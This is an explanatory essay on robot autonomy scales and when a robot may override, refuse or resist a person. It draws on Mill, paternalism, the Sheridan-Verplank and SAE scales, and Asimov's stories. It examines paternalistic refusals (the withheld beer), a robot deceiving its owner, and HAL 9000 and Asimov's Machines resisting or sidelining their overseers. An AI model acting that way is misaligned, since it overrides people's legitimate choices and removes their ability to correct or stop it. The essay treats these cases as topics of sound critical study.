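# Degrees of Robot Autonomy and When a Robot May Override a Person

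## What it means for a robot to override a person

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts physically. The word covers cars and aircraft with automatic controls as well as household and factory machines. People build robots to carry out instructions, but some robots decline an instruction, change it, or take control from the person in charge. An override occurs when the decision of either the person or the robot prevails over the other's. For example, a car can brake against its driver's wish, or a person can insist on a task that a robot has refused.

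Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, ask whether a machine should go against people's will or refuse their express orders. In one of their examples, a homeowner asks the household robot for a beer, and the robot refuses because the homeowner is an alcoholic. Nobody else is in obvious danger, and the request breaks no law. The engineers themselves are torn, because they believe that such machines exist to do what people ask, but also that a machine that always does so is not useful and may be unsafe.

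### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomy" differently. Engineers mean a machine's ability to work without a person's input at the time, and they grade it on numbered scales. According to Formosa's *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (2021), a machine is more autonomous the more kinds of input it can respond to and the more conditions it can act in unaided. Philosophers mean self-rule, a person's authority to make decisions about their own life. Their theories usually require competence, such as the ability to reflect on one's values, and authenticity, which means that those values are one's own and do not come from manipulation or coercion. Personal autonomy is also a moral principle that other people must respect, normally by seeking consent, and nobody at present owes a machine comparable respect.

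A person can gain autonomy by letting a robot make some decisions. Formosa gives the example of Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. Steering a tea-making robot across the room by remote control would give her more control over the robot but less time to read. A robot that finds its own way leaves her freer to do what she values. Whether she gains autonomy depends on which decisions she hands over. A robot that chose whom she dated or which school her child attended would reduce her autonomy somewhat, even if she had opted in and it chose well.

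A machine's level of autonomy is a poor predictor of whether it overrides anyone. Sally's robot makes dozens of decisions on the way to the kettle without overriding anyone. Grammar checkers are one step above the bottom of the autonomy scale that Mirsky (2025) proposes in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, but many now change a writer's words without asking.

### Command, intention and standing goal

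Someone who gives an order usually wants more than its literal fulfilment. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes a person's instructions from their intentions, and both from their preferences, interests and values. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and so, in a sense, did the researchers who trained a software agent to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

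Suppose a passenger tells a robot taxi to take the next left. Her intention is to reach the station, and she also has a standing goal of arriving unhurt on every trip. The road on the left is flooded, which she cannot see from the back seat. If the taxi drives on and turns at the following street, it disobeys her command but serves both her intention and her standing goal. Mirsky describes a similar case, in which a guide robot's handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing the handler cannot safely navigate. Mirsky calls such behaviour intelligent disobedience, by analogy with guide dogs, which are trained to disobey unsafe commands.

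The difficulty is that the taxi hears the command but has to infer the person's goals. Gabriel describes two obstacles to inferring goals from behaviour. Any stretch of behaviour is consistent with many different goals, and people's past choices reveal little about what they would want in situations they have rarely met, including emergencies. Since much of the case for overriding people concerns emergencies, a machine may have the least evidence about what the person wants when it has the most reason to depart from the command.

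What would be good for a person can also be mistaken for what that person wants. If the homeowner has told the robot that he is trying to stop drinking, refusing him the beer serves his own goal. If he has never said so, the goal of sobriety comes from the robot's makers, and the same refusal needs a quite different justification.

### From asking back to resisting a stop

The mildest way for a robot to respond to a questionable order is to ask about it or warn the person, then do what the person decides. This takes a little of the person's time and patience, but Mirsky notes that frequent or badly timed questions are intrusive, and on a fast road there may be no time to ask.

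When a robot refuses a request, it withholds its help. The homeowner can still walk to the fridge, so the decision remains largely his. This is less true the more someone depends on the robot. If Sally's robot does not bring her tea, she goes without, so refusing someone in her position deserves nearly as much scrutiny as physically interfering with them.

Altering the command goes further, because the robot now produces something nobody ordered, such as alcohol-free beer. Announcing the change matters a great deal, since it lets the person object and keeps him from acting on a false belief. Slavkovik and colleagues repeat a 1990 story by the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in which a household robot answers "OK, boss" to a request for beer, does not bring it, and explains twenty minutes later that it decided to do something else. The owner sends it back to the manufacturer. In *Claude's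 Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its language model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask for the same openness. If Claude does less than the whole task, it should say so and not pass off a weaker version as its best.

In a takeover, the machine acts against the person's current control input or in place of it. After a mistaken refusal, the person can still do the job by hand, but a mistaken takeover removes that option because the machine has overridden their steering or braking. The machine also directly causes whatever follows, such as an accident when it swerves to avoid an obstacle that was never there.

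The most extreme form of override is resisting a person's attempt to stop the robot. The milder forms leave someone able to correct the robot's error, though not always in time, but this one removes that ability. It would be justified only if the robot were right about the danger and also right that nobody trying to stop it knew better. Mirsky's cautionary example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that overrides its crew and puts their lives at risk. Askell and Carlsmith rule out this kind of resistance for Claude. It may disagree and decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent its legitimate overseers from stopping it. Their reason is that people cannot yet verify whether an AI model's values and abilities are good enough for its judgement to deserve that trust. Readiness to accept correction and shutdown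 is usually called corrigibility.

The ordering has exceptions. Askell and Carlsmith generally favor raising concerns or declining to proceed over more drastic steps, but they add that timing matters. A surgeon with doubts should turn down the operation rather than walk out halfway through it. Similarly, a care robot that stopped helping a patient halfway out of bed would be taking the more dangerous step, even though declining is nominally milder.

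### Grounds for overriding

Six grounds for overriding a person come up often: danger to other people, the person's mistake about the facts, incapacity, prior consent, the law, and the person's own good. They differ greatly in strength.

Danger to others is the least disputed reason for a robot to override a person. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a nurse robot that puts off a patient's request for a glass of water when another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. They argue that an operator should not be able to force through a command that endangers bystanders, because bystanders, unlike the operator, have had no chance to accept the risk.

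The classic statement of this ground is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that nobody may rightfully force a person to act or not to act, except to prevent harm to others. Mill writes that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may argue or plead with him, but not compel him. Mill excludes children and anyone else who still needs the care of others from the principle. He also considers harm to others necessary but not sufficient to justify interference, since the winner of a competitive examination harms the losers and nobody should step in.

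Mill was writing about society's power over the individual, so applying his principle to machines takes some care. It applies most directly to takeovers. A friend who won't fetch the beer compels nobody and is exercising his own liberty, since Mill leaves people free to keep their distance from conduct they dislike. But a household robot has no such liberty, so even its refusals need a reason that concerns some person's interests or rights.

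The last chapter of *On Liberty* gives the standard example of stopping someone who is mistaken about the facts. A man is about to step onto a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the water. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill would have people warn the man and then let him choose. Few machines could meet the standard of certainty, because a sensor gives only an estimate, with some rate of false alarms. A strict reading of Mill would therefore limit the machine to a warning whenever only the person is at risk. On a public road, other people are usually at risk too, which is one reason automatic braking is easier to defend than refusing someone a beer.

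Mill makes an exception to the rule about warnings on the ground of incapacity, when someone is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Formosa imagines a robot that reads a person's face, speech and breath, detects extremely strong emotion behind a command with serious consequences, and holds off until the person has calmed down. The delay has the advantage of returning the decision to the person afterwards. But the robot has to diagnose a state of mind, and its sensors may have trouble distinguishing a person who is furious for good reason from one who has lost control.

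Philosophers discuss the last two grounds under the heading of soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* analyzes paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes that this will benefit them. A soft paternalist accepts such interference only where the choice may not be voluntary or informed. For Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, the test is whether the person chose the action in a substantially voluntary way. In the bridge case, soft paternalism permits holding the man back long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge's condition. If he knows and still wants to cross, he must be free to go.

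A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then, purely for his own good. The argument for doing so is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, we have no obvious reason not to. Arneson reports two replies. The first is that allowing such interference tends, over time, to do net harm, or at least to achieve less than a flat ban on it would. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. A middle position distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. On this view, others may restrain someone who jumps from a window believing he will float to the ground, because he is wrong about a fact, but not someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, since he is at worst wrong about values. The alcoholic's request for a beer is hard to classify. Addiction may make the request less than voluntary, in which case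 refusing it would be soft paternalism. But plenty of people who drink too much know what they are doing, and a robot that treats every unwise request as evidence of incapacity is in effect practising hard paternalism.

Interference that a person has agreed to in advance is not paternalism under the encyclopedia's definition. The homeowner might tell the robot on Monday to refuse him beer on Friday. On Friday he will probably demand it anyway, and somebody has to decide which instruction counts. Mill limits such arrangements by arguing that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, since he would give up all future use of the freedom that justifies letting him make contracts. The Monday instruction gives up very little by comparison, and it seems unobjectionable as long as the homeowner can cancel it while sober. Hypothetical consent is a weaker justification. Some philosophers defend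 compulsory seat belts by arguing that people would agree to them if they properly accounted for their tendency to discount future benefits. But hypothetical consent is much easier to claim than actual consent, and a manufacturer could claim it for almost anything.

The law gives a robot a different kind of reason to override a person. Suppose a passenger orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn and points out that the street is empty and has no cameras. The taxi refuses, because the turn is illegal whether or not anyone is watching. How much weight this reason deserves depends on the law's purpose. A traffic rule mainly protects other people, while a law requiring motorcycle helmets is itself paternalistic, so a machine that enforces it raises the old dispute over whether the law should exist. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users overrule many refusals of this kind, provided that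 they understand the violation and accept liability for it.

### Whether a programmed machine can disobey

Some researchers object that a robot that refuses a homeowner's order is not really disobedient, because it is obeying the developers who programmed it. Mirsky answers that the disobedience is towards the user, not the developer. From the homeowner's perspective, the robot has refused an order, regardless of how it came to be able to refuse. This answer does not apply to breakdowns, since a factory arm that halts because its motor has failed only looks disobedient.

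Mirsky's reply holds, but it shifts the dispute to the manufacturer's authority. If the robot withholds the beer because its manufacturer decided that it should, the manufacturer has overridden the homeowner through the robot, and he may fairly ask what entitles a company to decide what he drinks at home. Mirsky would leave critical design choices, such as the threshold at which a surgical robot acts on its own, to human developers working within regulation. That makes someone answerable for those choices but doesn't give the user any say in them.

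The developer's control may also be loose. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a machine that learns from experience which commands to question, and its makers might not foresee a particular refusal. A design choice also applies to every copy of the product, and Askell and Carlsmith raise the same point about the errors of AI systems that operate at scale. A badly set threshold could lead every robot the company has sold to wrongly withhold a beer, whereas a friend who does so makes the mistake in only one house.

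## How levels of robot autonomy are defined and chosen

A robot's engineers decide how much of the work it will do by itself long before the manufacturer sets the threshold at which it withholds a beer. They usually describe this as a level of autonomy, a step on a scale that runs from full human control to none. The best-known scale comes from undersea work. Divers in the 1970s were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked there alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranked the ways in which a human operator and a computer could divide the job.

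### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The original table ran to three pages, and most people know it from a condensed version. The one in *Autonomy*, a page of an online survey of human-robot interaction, goes roughly like this:

1. The human does everything, without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
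6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always tells the human.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if the human asks.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

The human loses the power of approval between levels 5 and 6. Suppose an undersea vehicle proposes to cut a cable while the operator is away. At level 5 the vehicle waits for approval. At level 6 it cuts the cable unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. The operator also loses the veto between levels 6 and 7, and at level 7 is told about the cut only after it has happened. From there up to level 9 the operator loses only information, which still matters because people can't correct behavior they never hear about.

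The scale covers decisions much better than it covers the work that precedes them, such as selecting information. Even at level 2, a computer that chooses which sonar echoes to show the operator has a good deal of influence over the cable, but the ten levels don't account for it.

### Sensing, planning and acting

Beer, Fisk and Rogers make the same criticism in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, and they designed their own scale to address it. They define a robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can sense its environment, plan and act to reach a goal with little or no outside control. A person may set the goal. For each of the scale's ten levels, they ask who senses, who plans and who acts.

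| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual teleoperation | Human | Human | Human | The person controls every movement |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Both | The robot helps with a movement, such as gripping, when the person prompts it |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | Both | Human | Both | The person drives, and the robot steers away from obstacles unprompted |
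| 4. Batch processing | Both | Human | Robot | The person makes the plan and the robot carries it out |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Robot | Both work out plans and the person picks one |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot does the task, and the person may step in with a new plan |
| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot does the task and asks for help when it has difficulty |
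| 8. Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot | The person watches throughout and can override the robot |
| 9. Executive control | Robot | Mostly robot | Robot | The person may give a general goal, and the robot does the rest |
| 10. Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | No person takes part |

The three middle columns don't fully determine the level, because levels 5, 6 and 7 divide the work in the same way and differ only in who takes the initiative. Beer and colleagues describe the borders between levels as blurred and the levels as approximations.

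### Choosing a level for one robot

To choose a robot's level of autonomy, Beer and colleagues ask what the task is, which parts of it the robot should do, and to what extent it can do them. The level applies to a specific task in a specific setting. In their example, the Roomba vacuum cleaner could vacuum a flat floor by itself but could not handle stairs or empty its own dust bin, so it counted as autonomous at vacuuming a room but only partly autonomous at cleaning a house.

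A good test of the procedure is the robot that brings Sally tea from the kitchen of an ordinary flat, with rugs, a cat and a door that sticks. She can't see the kitchen from her chair, so the robot has to do nearly all the sensing. They share the planning, since she decides whether and when she wants tea and the robot works out the route. The robot does all the acting. If it did every part reliably, it would belong at level 9. But robots struggle in unstructured surroundings. In an analysis of failure logs that Beer and colleagues cite, robots in the field failed about ten times as often as robots in research use. A robot stuck behind a door with a full cup needs to be able to ask someone for help, so level 7 is the better choice.

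The next consideration is the task's criticality, meaning how bad an error would be. Hot tea scalds, so an engineer might leave the trip at level 7 and have the robot wait for Sally to tell it to let go of the cup.

If the same robot brings her pills in the same home, a mistake about which pill to bring could kill her. Beer and colleagues point to a questionnaire in which older adults preferred a human to decide which medicine they should take, but did not have that preference for less critical jobs such as delivering it. So a nurse makes the plan and the robot carries it out, which is level 4. Accountability is another reason to leave the plan to a person, since a robot can't answer for its errors. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people who had to justify their performance missed fewer of the automation's errors than people who didn't, so someone should tell the nurse that she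 is responsible for the pill schedule.

The last step in the procedure is to check how the robot has affected the people around it. If a nurse has stopped checking the schedule because the robot has never been wrong, the engineers should go back and give her more of the task.

A robot's autonomy is hard to measure. One method uses the share of time the robot works without help, so a teleoperated robot scores 0% and a fully autonomous one 100%. Another uses neglect tolerance, the length of time a person can safely leave the robot alone. Both measures depend on the owner as well as the robot, because a nervous owner who often takes control lowers the score of a robot that works well. Beer and colleagues suggest also counting the subtasks the robot completes, but this gives choosing the medicine the same weight as driving down the corridor.

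The framework also has no rule for weighing the answers against each other. Beer and colleagues offer it as guidance and warn against treating it as a method. Two careful engineers could agree on every fact about Sally's flat and still choose levels 7 and 9, because one cares more about letting her read uninterrupted. None of the questions covers what the robot should do if Sally shouts "stop" while the cup is in mid-air.

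### What justifies a level

Researchers often don't explain why they chose a robot's level of autonomy. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review of robots that help people through social interaction, is partly an attempt to fill that gap.

A robot's skill at a task is a reason to raise its level of autonomy, but not a sufficient one. Beer and colleagues cite several experiments in which high levels of automation beat low ones only if the automation was 100% reliable. When it failed at a high level, performance fell sharply and operators took longer to recover. No robot in a home or a hospital is 100% reliable, so whoever chooses the level also has to know how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could correct it.

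Reversibility is therefore a separate consideration. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 7, the robot acts and then tells the human. This is fine for a route through the flat, since the robot can turn round, but useless once someone has swallowed a pill the robot gave them. An engineer can reasonably set a high level for actions that someone can undo and keep the rest at level 5 or below, even if the robot is equally good at both.

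Time pressure, by contrast, favors more autonomy. A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. If the operator needs three seconds to look up, read the proposal and understand it, a system with a two-second veto is nominally at level 6 but in practice at level 7. Some dangers leave less time than that, which is why some fighter aircraft have systems that pull them up just before they would hit the ground. But a shortage of time only justifies letting the machine act first, not leaving it in control once the danger has passed and the operator has time to decide.

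Workload is harder to assess. Handing over the tedious parts of a job frees a person to do the rest, but it can leave them without the understanding of the situation they need when the machine fails. Beer and colleagues describe a case study in which a science team used a remote robot to look for signs of life in a desert, at three levels of autonomy. The operators were confused at every level, but about different things. At the low level they didn't understand what the robot could perceive, at the medium level they had trouble working out what it was doing, and at the high level they had trouble working out why it had made particular decisions.

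One option is to let the level of autonomy vary. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes kitchen robots for people who give commands by eye tracking and EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the lowest setting, users steer the robot and order each action. At the middle setting, they pick a landmark and the robot drives there. At the highest, they indicate only what they want to eat or drink. Someone who finds it tiring to give commands this way has good reason to choose the highest setting.

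In some systems only the user can change the level of autonomy, and in others the robot can too. A robot that moves itself from level 4 to level 8 because it judges its user to be overloaded may be right about the overload. But it has still overridden the user about how much control she has, which is more important than which route the robot takes.

People can feel less accountable as a robot's level of autonomy rises. In another experiment that Beer and colleagues report, a robot helped people assemble Lego, and those who perceived it as more autonomous blamed themselves less for errors. This is a problem for designs that keep a person nominally in charge of a very independent machine, because they depend on that person feeling responsible.

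### What a single scale hides

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) has a separate scale for cars, which grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2 the human is the driver, even if the car steers and keeps its distance, because the human has to watch the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions but may prompt the human to take over. At Level 4, also limited to certain conditions, it has to reach a safe state without human help. Level 5 has no such limit on conditions. A driver can tell from the level whether he may look at his phone, for example. The scale covers only sustained driving, so a car whose only automation is brief emergency braking is at Level 0.

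Robotics researchers have mostly treated autonomy as the absence of a human operator. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers from four leading conferences and journals. Of these, 238 used "autonomous" only as a label for the robot. Another 235 gave or implied a definition, and in 178 of those, about three quarters, autonomy meant little or no operator involvement.

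Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy and distinguish it from five other forms. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally. Shared autonomy is the degree to which the robot and operator both do so. Non-deterministic autonomy is how much of the robot's behaviour the programmers leave open until it is running. A robot told to go forward a metre and turn left has little of it, while one given only a destination has more. Cognitive autonomy covers reasoning and decisions, including moral ones, and physical autonomy covers freedom of movement and an independent energy supply.

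The benefit of this distinction is clearest for machines that the usual scales group together. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones both need a lot from their operator, so both have low operational autonomy. But the drones do a great deal themselves, while the teleoperated robot would sit idle without its operator. A scale with human control at one end and robot control at the other can't represent this difference, because it treats 90% human involvement as 10% robot involvement. Kim and colleagues also think the distinction explains why one study found that autonomy increases people's trust in a robot and another found that it reduces trust. The first study seems to have varied the amount of human intervention, and the second the robot's cognitive abilities.

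Kim and colleagues list the ability to disregard human commands as a particularly important part of decision-making, but only one of the 500 papers in their count used it. Mirsky's scale, which takes disobedience into account, did not appear until 2025.

Some newer scales for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, define autonomy by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes five such levels. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over at any point, and at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only read the activity logs and press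 an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues rightly worry that approvals at level 4 can become meaningless. A user who clicks "yes" forty times a day is giving approval, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but has about as much control as someone at level 7 of that scale, where the machine acts first and informs the person afterward.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that make their own agents, adopts Feng's levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's levels with those that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both scales have a "consultant" level, but the consultant is the AI in Morris's scale (level 2) and the user in Feng's (level 3). A buyer who hears that a product works "at consultant level" therefore can't tell whether the AI advises the user or the user advises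 the AI.

Some critics would drop the levels entirely. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using them. It objected that people read the scales as if a vehicle operated at one level throughout, and as if each level were harder to engineer than the one below. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw and colleagues, 2013) lists among its myths the beliefs that autonomy is a single dimension and that levels of autonomy are scientifically useful. A single number blurs the distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* defines a self-sufficient agent as one that can do a task without help, and a self-directed agent as one that can choose its own goals. A dishwasher, for example, is very self-sufficient but not self-directed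 at all.

*Autonomy* reports a milder objection from Miller and Parasuraman, who argue that levels work for subtasks but that a single level for a whole system is an average. For example, if Sally's robot chooses its route at level 9 and hands over the cup at level 5, its average is level 7, which describes neither subtask.

Defenders of autonomy levels can point to the SAE levels for driving automation, which the ARC framework cites as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake. Regulators do need a short term to which they can attach duties. This is a good reason to have levels, but not to rely on them alone. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, answers the critics better. It keeps a graded scale but calls for four separate descriptions: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend or explain;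 how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable.

### Acting by default and prevailing in a conflict

It makes sense to describe the power to override separately from the level of autonomy, because people may still be able to override a highly autonomous robot. A warehouse robot that carries shelves all night, finds its own routes and recharges itself is at level 9 on Beer's scale, and it works for hours without needing anyone's attention. Yet a person prevails in any disagreement with it, because a worker on the floor can press its stop button and the shift supervisor can cancel its jobs from a desk.

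Automatic emergency braking is the reverse case. The driver does all the driving, so a car with no other aids is at SAE Level 0. The system does nothing on most journeys, but if it detects a collision coming, it takes over and brakes, even if the driver is pressing the accelerator. UN rules for these systems require carmakers to let drivers interrupt the braking. Drivers have less control over anti-lock brakes. When a driver brakes hard enough to lock the wheels, the system eases the pressure, and it keeps doing so however hard the driver presses the pedal.

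The same reversal occurs within Beer's own scale. At level 3 the robot steers away from an obstacle that the person is driving it toward, while at level 8 the robot does the task and the person can override it.

The comparison with the car is fairer if the level is assigned to emergency braking alone. On that subtask the car acts and then tells the driver, which is Sheridan and Verplank's level 7, well above the bottom of the scale. This removes the paradox of a machine with no autonomy overriding a person, but the level still doesn't show whether the driver can override the braking. Two cars at level 7 might both brake unasked and sound a buzzer, while only one stops braking when the driver presses hard on the accelerator.

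Sheridan and Verplank settle the conflict at some levels. At level 5 the human's refusal is final, at level 6 it is final if it comes in time, and at level 10 the computer ignores the human. But levels 7 to 9 specify only what the human is told. The top levels of different scales also disagree. At the top of Feng's scale, the person is an observer with an off switch, which a machine at Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 would presumably ignore.

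A company that made this mistake and tightened its controls by level alone would put most of its effort into the warehouse robot, which anyone nearby can stop, and very little into a low-level aid that nobody can override. To avoid this, engineers have to specify for each kind of conflict whose input prevails, for how long, and who can cancel the result. Laws on human oversight settle some of these questions. The rest are design choices, which can differ between people as well as between machines. For example, the warehouse worker can stop the robot but can't send it anywhere else, while the supervisor can do both.

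## Asimov's Second Law and its exceptions

The best-known rule about whose decision prevails when a robot and a person disagree comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, first spelled out his Three Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot must not injure anyone or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm." Under the Second, it must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

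Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless their orders conflict with the First Law. If a foreman orders it to fetch a crate from a burning warehouse, it has to go, because obedience ranks above its own survival. If he orders it to drop the crate on a colleague, it has to refuse. If the crate has already fallen on the colleague and the foreman orders the robot to leave him there, it has to lift the crate anyway. In this last case the robot has to act against an express order, not just decline to carry one out, because the First Law also forbids it to let a person come to harm "through inaction".

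### How much the words "through inaction" permit

Read literally, these words require a robot to interfere almost constantly, because the First Law sets no minimum for how likely or serious the harm must be, or how soon it must come. Refusing to bring the alcoholic homeowner a beer would not be enough. He could still walk to the fridge, so the robot would have to stand in front of it. It would also have to keep him off his ladder and take away his cigarettes. Ordering it to stop wouldn't help, because the Second Law gives way to the First. This is hard paternalism with no exceptions, since the robot would have to hold back even a man who knew that Mill's bridge was unsafe and still wanted to cross.

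Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes an extreme case, in which robots built to serve people and guard them from harm stop them from cooking or using tools, and operate on the brains of those who are still unhappy.

The clause also has no distance limit. A robot bringing Sally her tea would have to leave to help whenever it learned that someone across town was in danger, and this would happen so often that she would rarely get her tea.

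An obvious fix is to limit the clause to harm that is serious, imminent and not accepted by the person at risk. Lifeguards follow roughly this rule. But the robot would have to judge each of these conditions without guidance from the First Law, and for the last it would need to know what risks the person has accepted.

### Three stories as tests of the rule

Many of Asimov's robot stories are about ways the laws go wrong. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a distant pool. They need it to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun, but Donovan gives the order casually and doesn't mention that their lives depend on it. Speedy is an expensive model, so its makers have strengthened the Third Law, and something near the pool could destroy it. The laws work as competing pressures of varying strength. The order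 drives Speedy toward the pool until the danger is great enough for self-protection to drive it back, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. Powell breaks the deadlock by walking out into the heat until he is in obvious danger, which triggers the First Law.

A strict ranking of the laws would not have been much better, because it would have sent Speedy straight into the danger, perhaps to its destruction before it had collected anything. Speedy also couldn't know how much Donovan's order mattered, since Donovan never told it. It should have come back and reported the problem. That would have taken no authority away from the engineers, but none of the Three Laws requires it.

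In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers at a space station sometimes work near radiation that is harmless to people for short periods but ruins robots. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue them, so the manufacturer supplies a few without the First Law's inaction clause, leaving only the ban on harming people. One researcher loses his temper with one of these robots and tells it to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 identical-looking robots, and it deceives everyone who tries to identify it.

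The careless order clearly shows how a command can differ from what the speaker intends. It is also hard to cancel. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, points out that the person with the most authority over that robot gave it with great urgency, so nobody can overrule it.

The weakened First Law is the more serious fault. Calvin explains that a robot without the inaction clause could let go of a heavy weight above someone, because it would know it could catch the weight in time. The robot could then decide not to catch it, and nothing in its laws would forbid that. The researchers therefore need the clause for their safety, even though it prevents them from working. A narrower duty would serve them better. The robot would have to prevent any harm it had itself set in motion, and otherwise leave people to the risks they had knowingly taken on. It would also need some duty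 of rescue, since the narrower duty alone would let it ignore a drowning stranger.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers called the Machines run the world's economy. Small faults appear in production, and the few people who lose their positions turn out to belong to a movement that opposes the Machines. Calvin concludes that the Machines arranged this. They have widened the First Law from individual people to humanity, and they do a little harm to a few opponents to stay in charge, because they calculate that humanity would suffer without them. They don't explain themselves, since the truth would hurt people's pride.

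Asimov later made this an explicit Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Researchers still use the Zeroth Law. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a language model to check an answer against all four laws, with the safety of humanity placed above that of individuals.

The Machines may be right about the economy, but nobody in the story can check, and the Machines have pushed aside the critics, who are best placed to find a mistake. The wider law also reverses the original ranking. Self-protection comes last among the Three Laws, but if humanity needs the Machines, protecting themselves becomes part of their highest duty, and so does resisting anyone who wants to switch them off. Asimov acknowledged the problem of checking in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), where a robot that has lived under the Zeroth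 Law for thousands of years admits that harm to a person can be estimated, whereas humanity is an abstraction.

### What the laws leave out

The laws don't define harm. A surgical robot has to cut people open, which is an injury in the ordinary sense. In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm, and the lies hurt them more.

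The laws also do not rank the people who give orders. Calvin speaks of one person having more authority than another, but the Second Law refers only to human beings. A burglar who told a household robot to carry the television to his van would be giving it a valid order, since losing a television injures nobody. If the homeowner told it to stop, the robot would have two valid orders and no rule for choosing between them.

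Consent makes no difference under the First Law either. A patient who has agreed to a risky operation and a man forced onto the operating table both count as people about to come to harm.

In 2009, the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods also criticized the laws for treating the robot as the party responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it. Asimov's laws give none of these people any duties. If Speedy had been a real product, investigators would have asked who strengthened its Third Law and whether anyone had told Donovan.

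Murphy and Woods also doubted that robots could follow the laws at all, because they thought robots could not reliably recognise people or understand open-ended speech. The point about speech is now out of date, since robots can carry out household tasks from an ordinary spoken request. Recognising danger remains harder for robots than understanding speech.

### Murphy and Woods's replacement laws

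Murphy and Woods proposed three laws of their own. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. In practice, they want safety plans, recorders like an aircraft's black box, and a planned response to foreseeable trouble such as a lost radio signal. The second is that "a robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to someone else.

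The second law is the most useful of the three for deciding who may override whom. Under it, a robot no longer has to treat everything a person says as an order from a superior. It could ignore a hacker. If someone gave an order beyond their authority, it could politely ask them to have a superior confirm it. It would heed a homeowner's "stop" but not a burglar's orders.

But a robot that knows who may give it an order still needs to know when to refuse that person. The homeowner acts within his role as the robot's owner when he orders a beer. Whether the robot should bring it depends on what he has said about his drinking, and the word "appropriate" doesn't settle that. It also matters who defines the roles. If a hospital defined a patient as someone whose refusals a robot may disregard, a robot that disregarded them would comply with the letter of the second law, though the hospital might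 breach the first.

Murphy and Woods use professional standards in place of the missing definition of harm. This works well where standards exist, as in medical devices, whose makers have done extensive research on how robots sense the pressure of a scalpel. It works less well for a new kind of household machine that no profession has experience with. Murphy and Woods give no separate rule for consent to risk, although a role can include such consent, as a firefighter's does.

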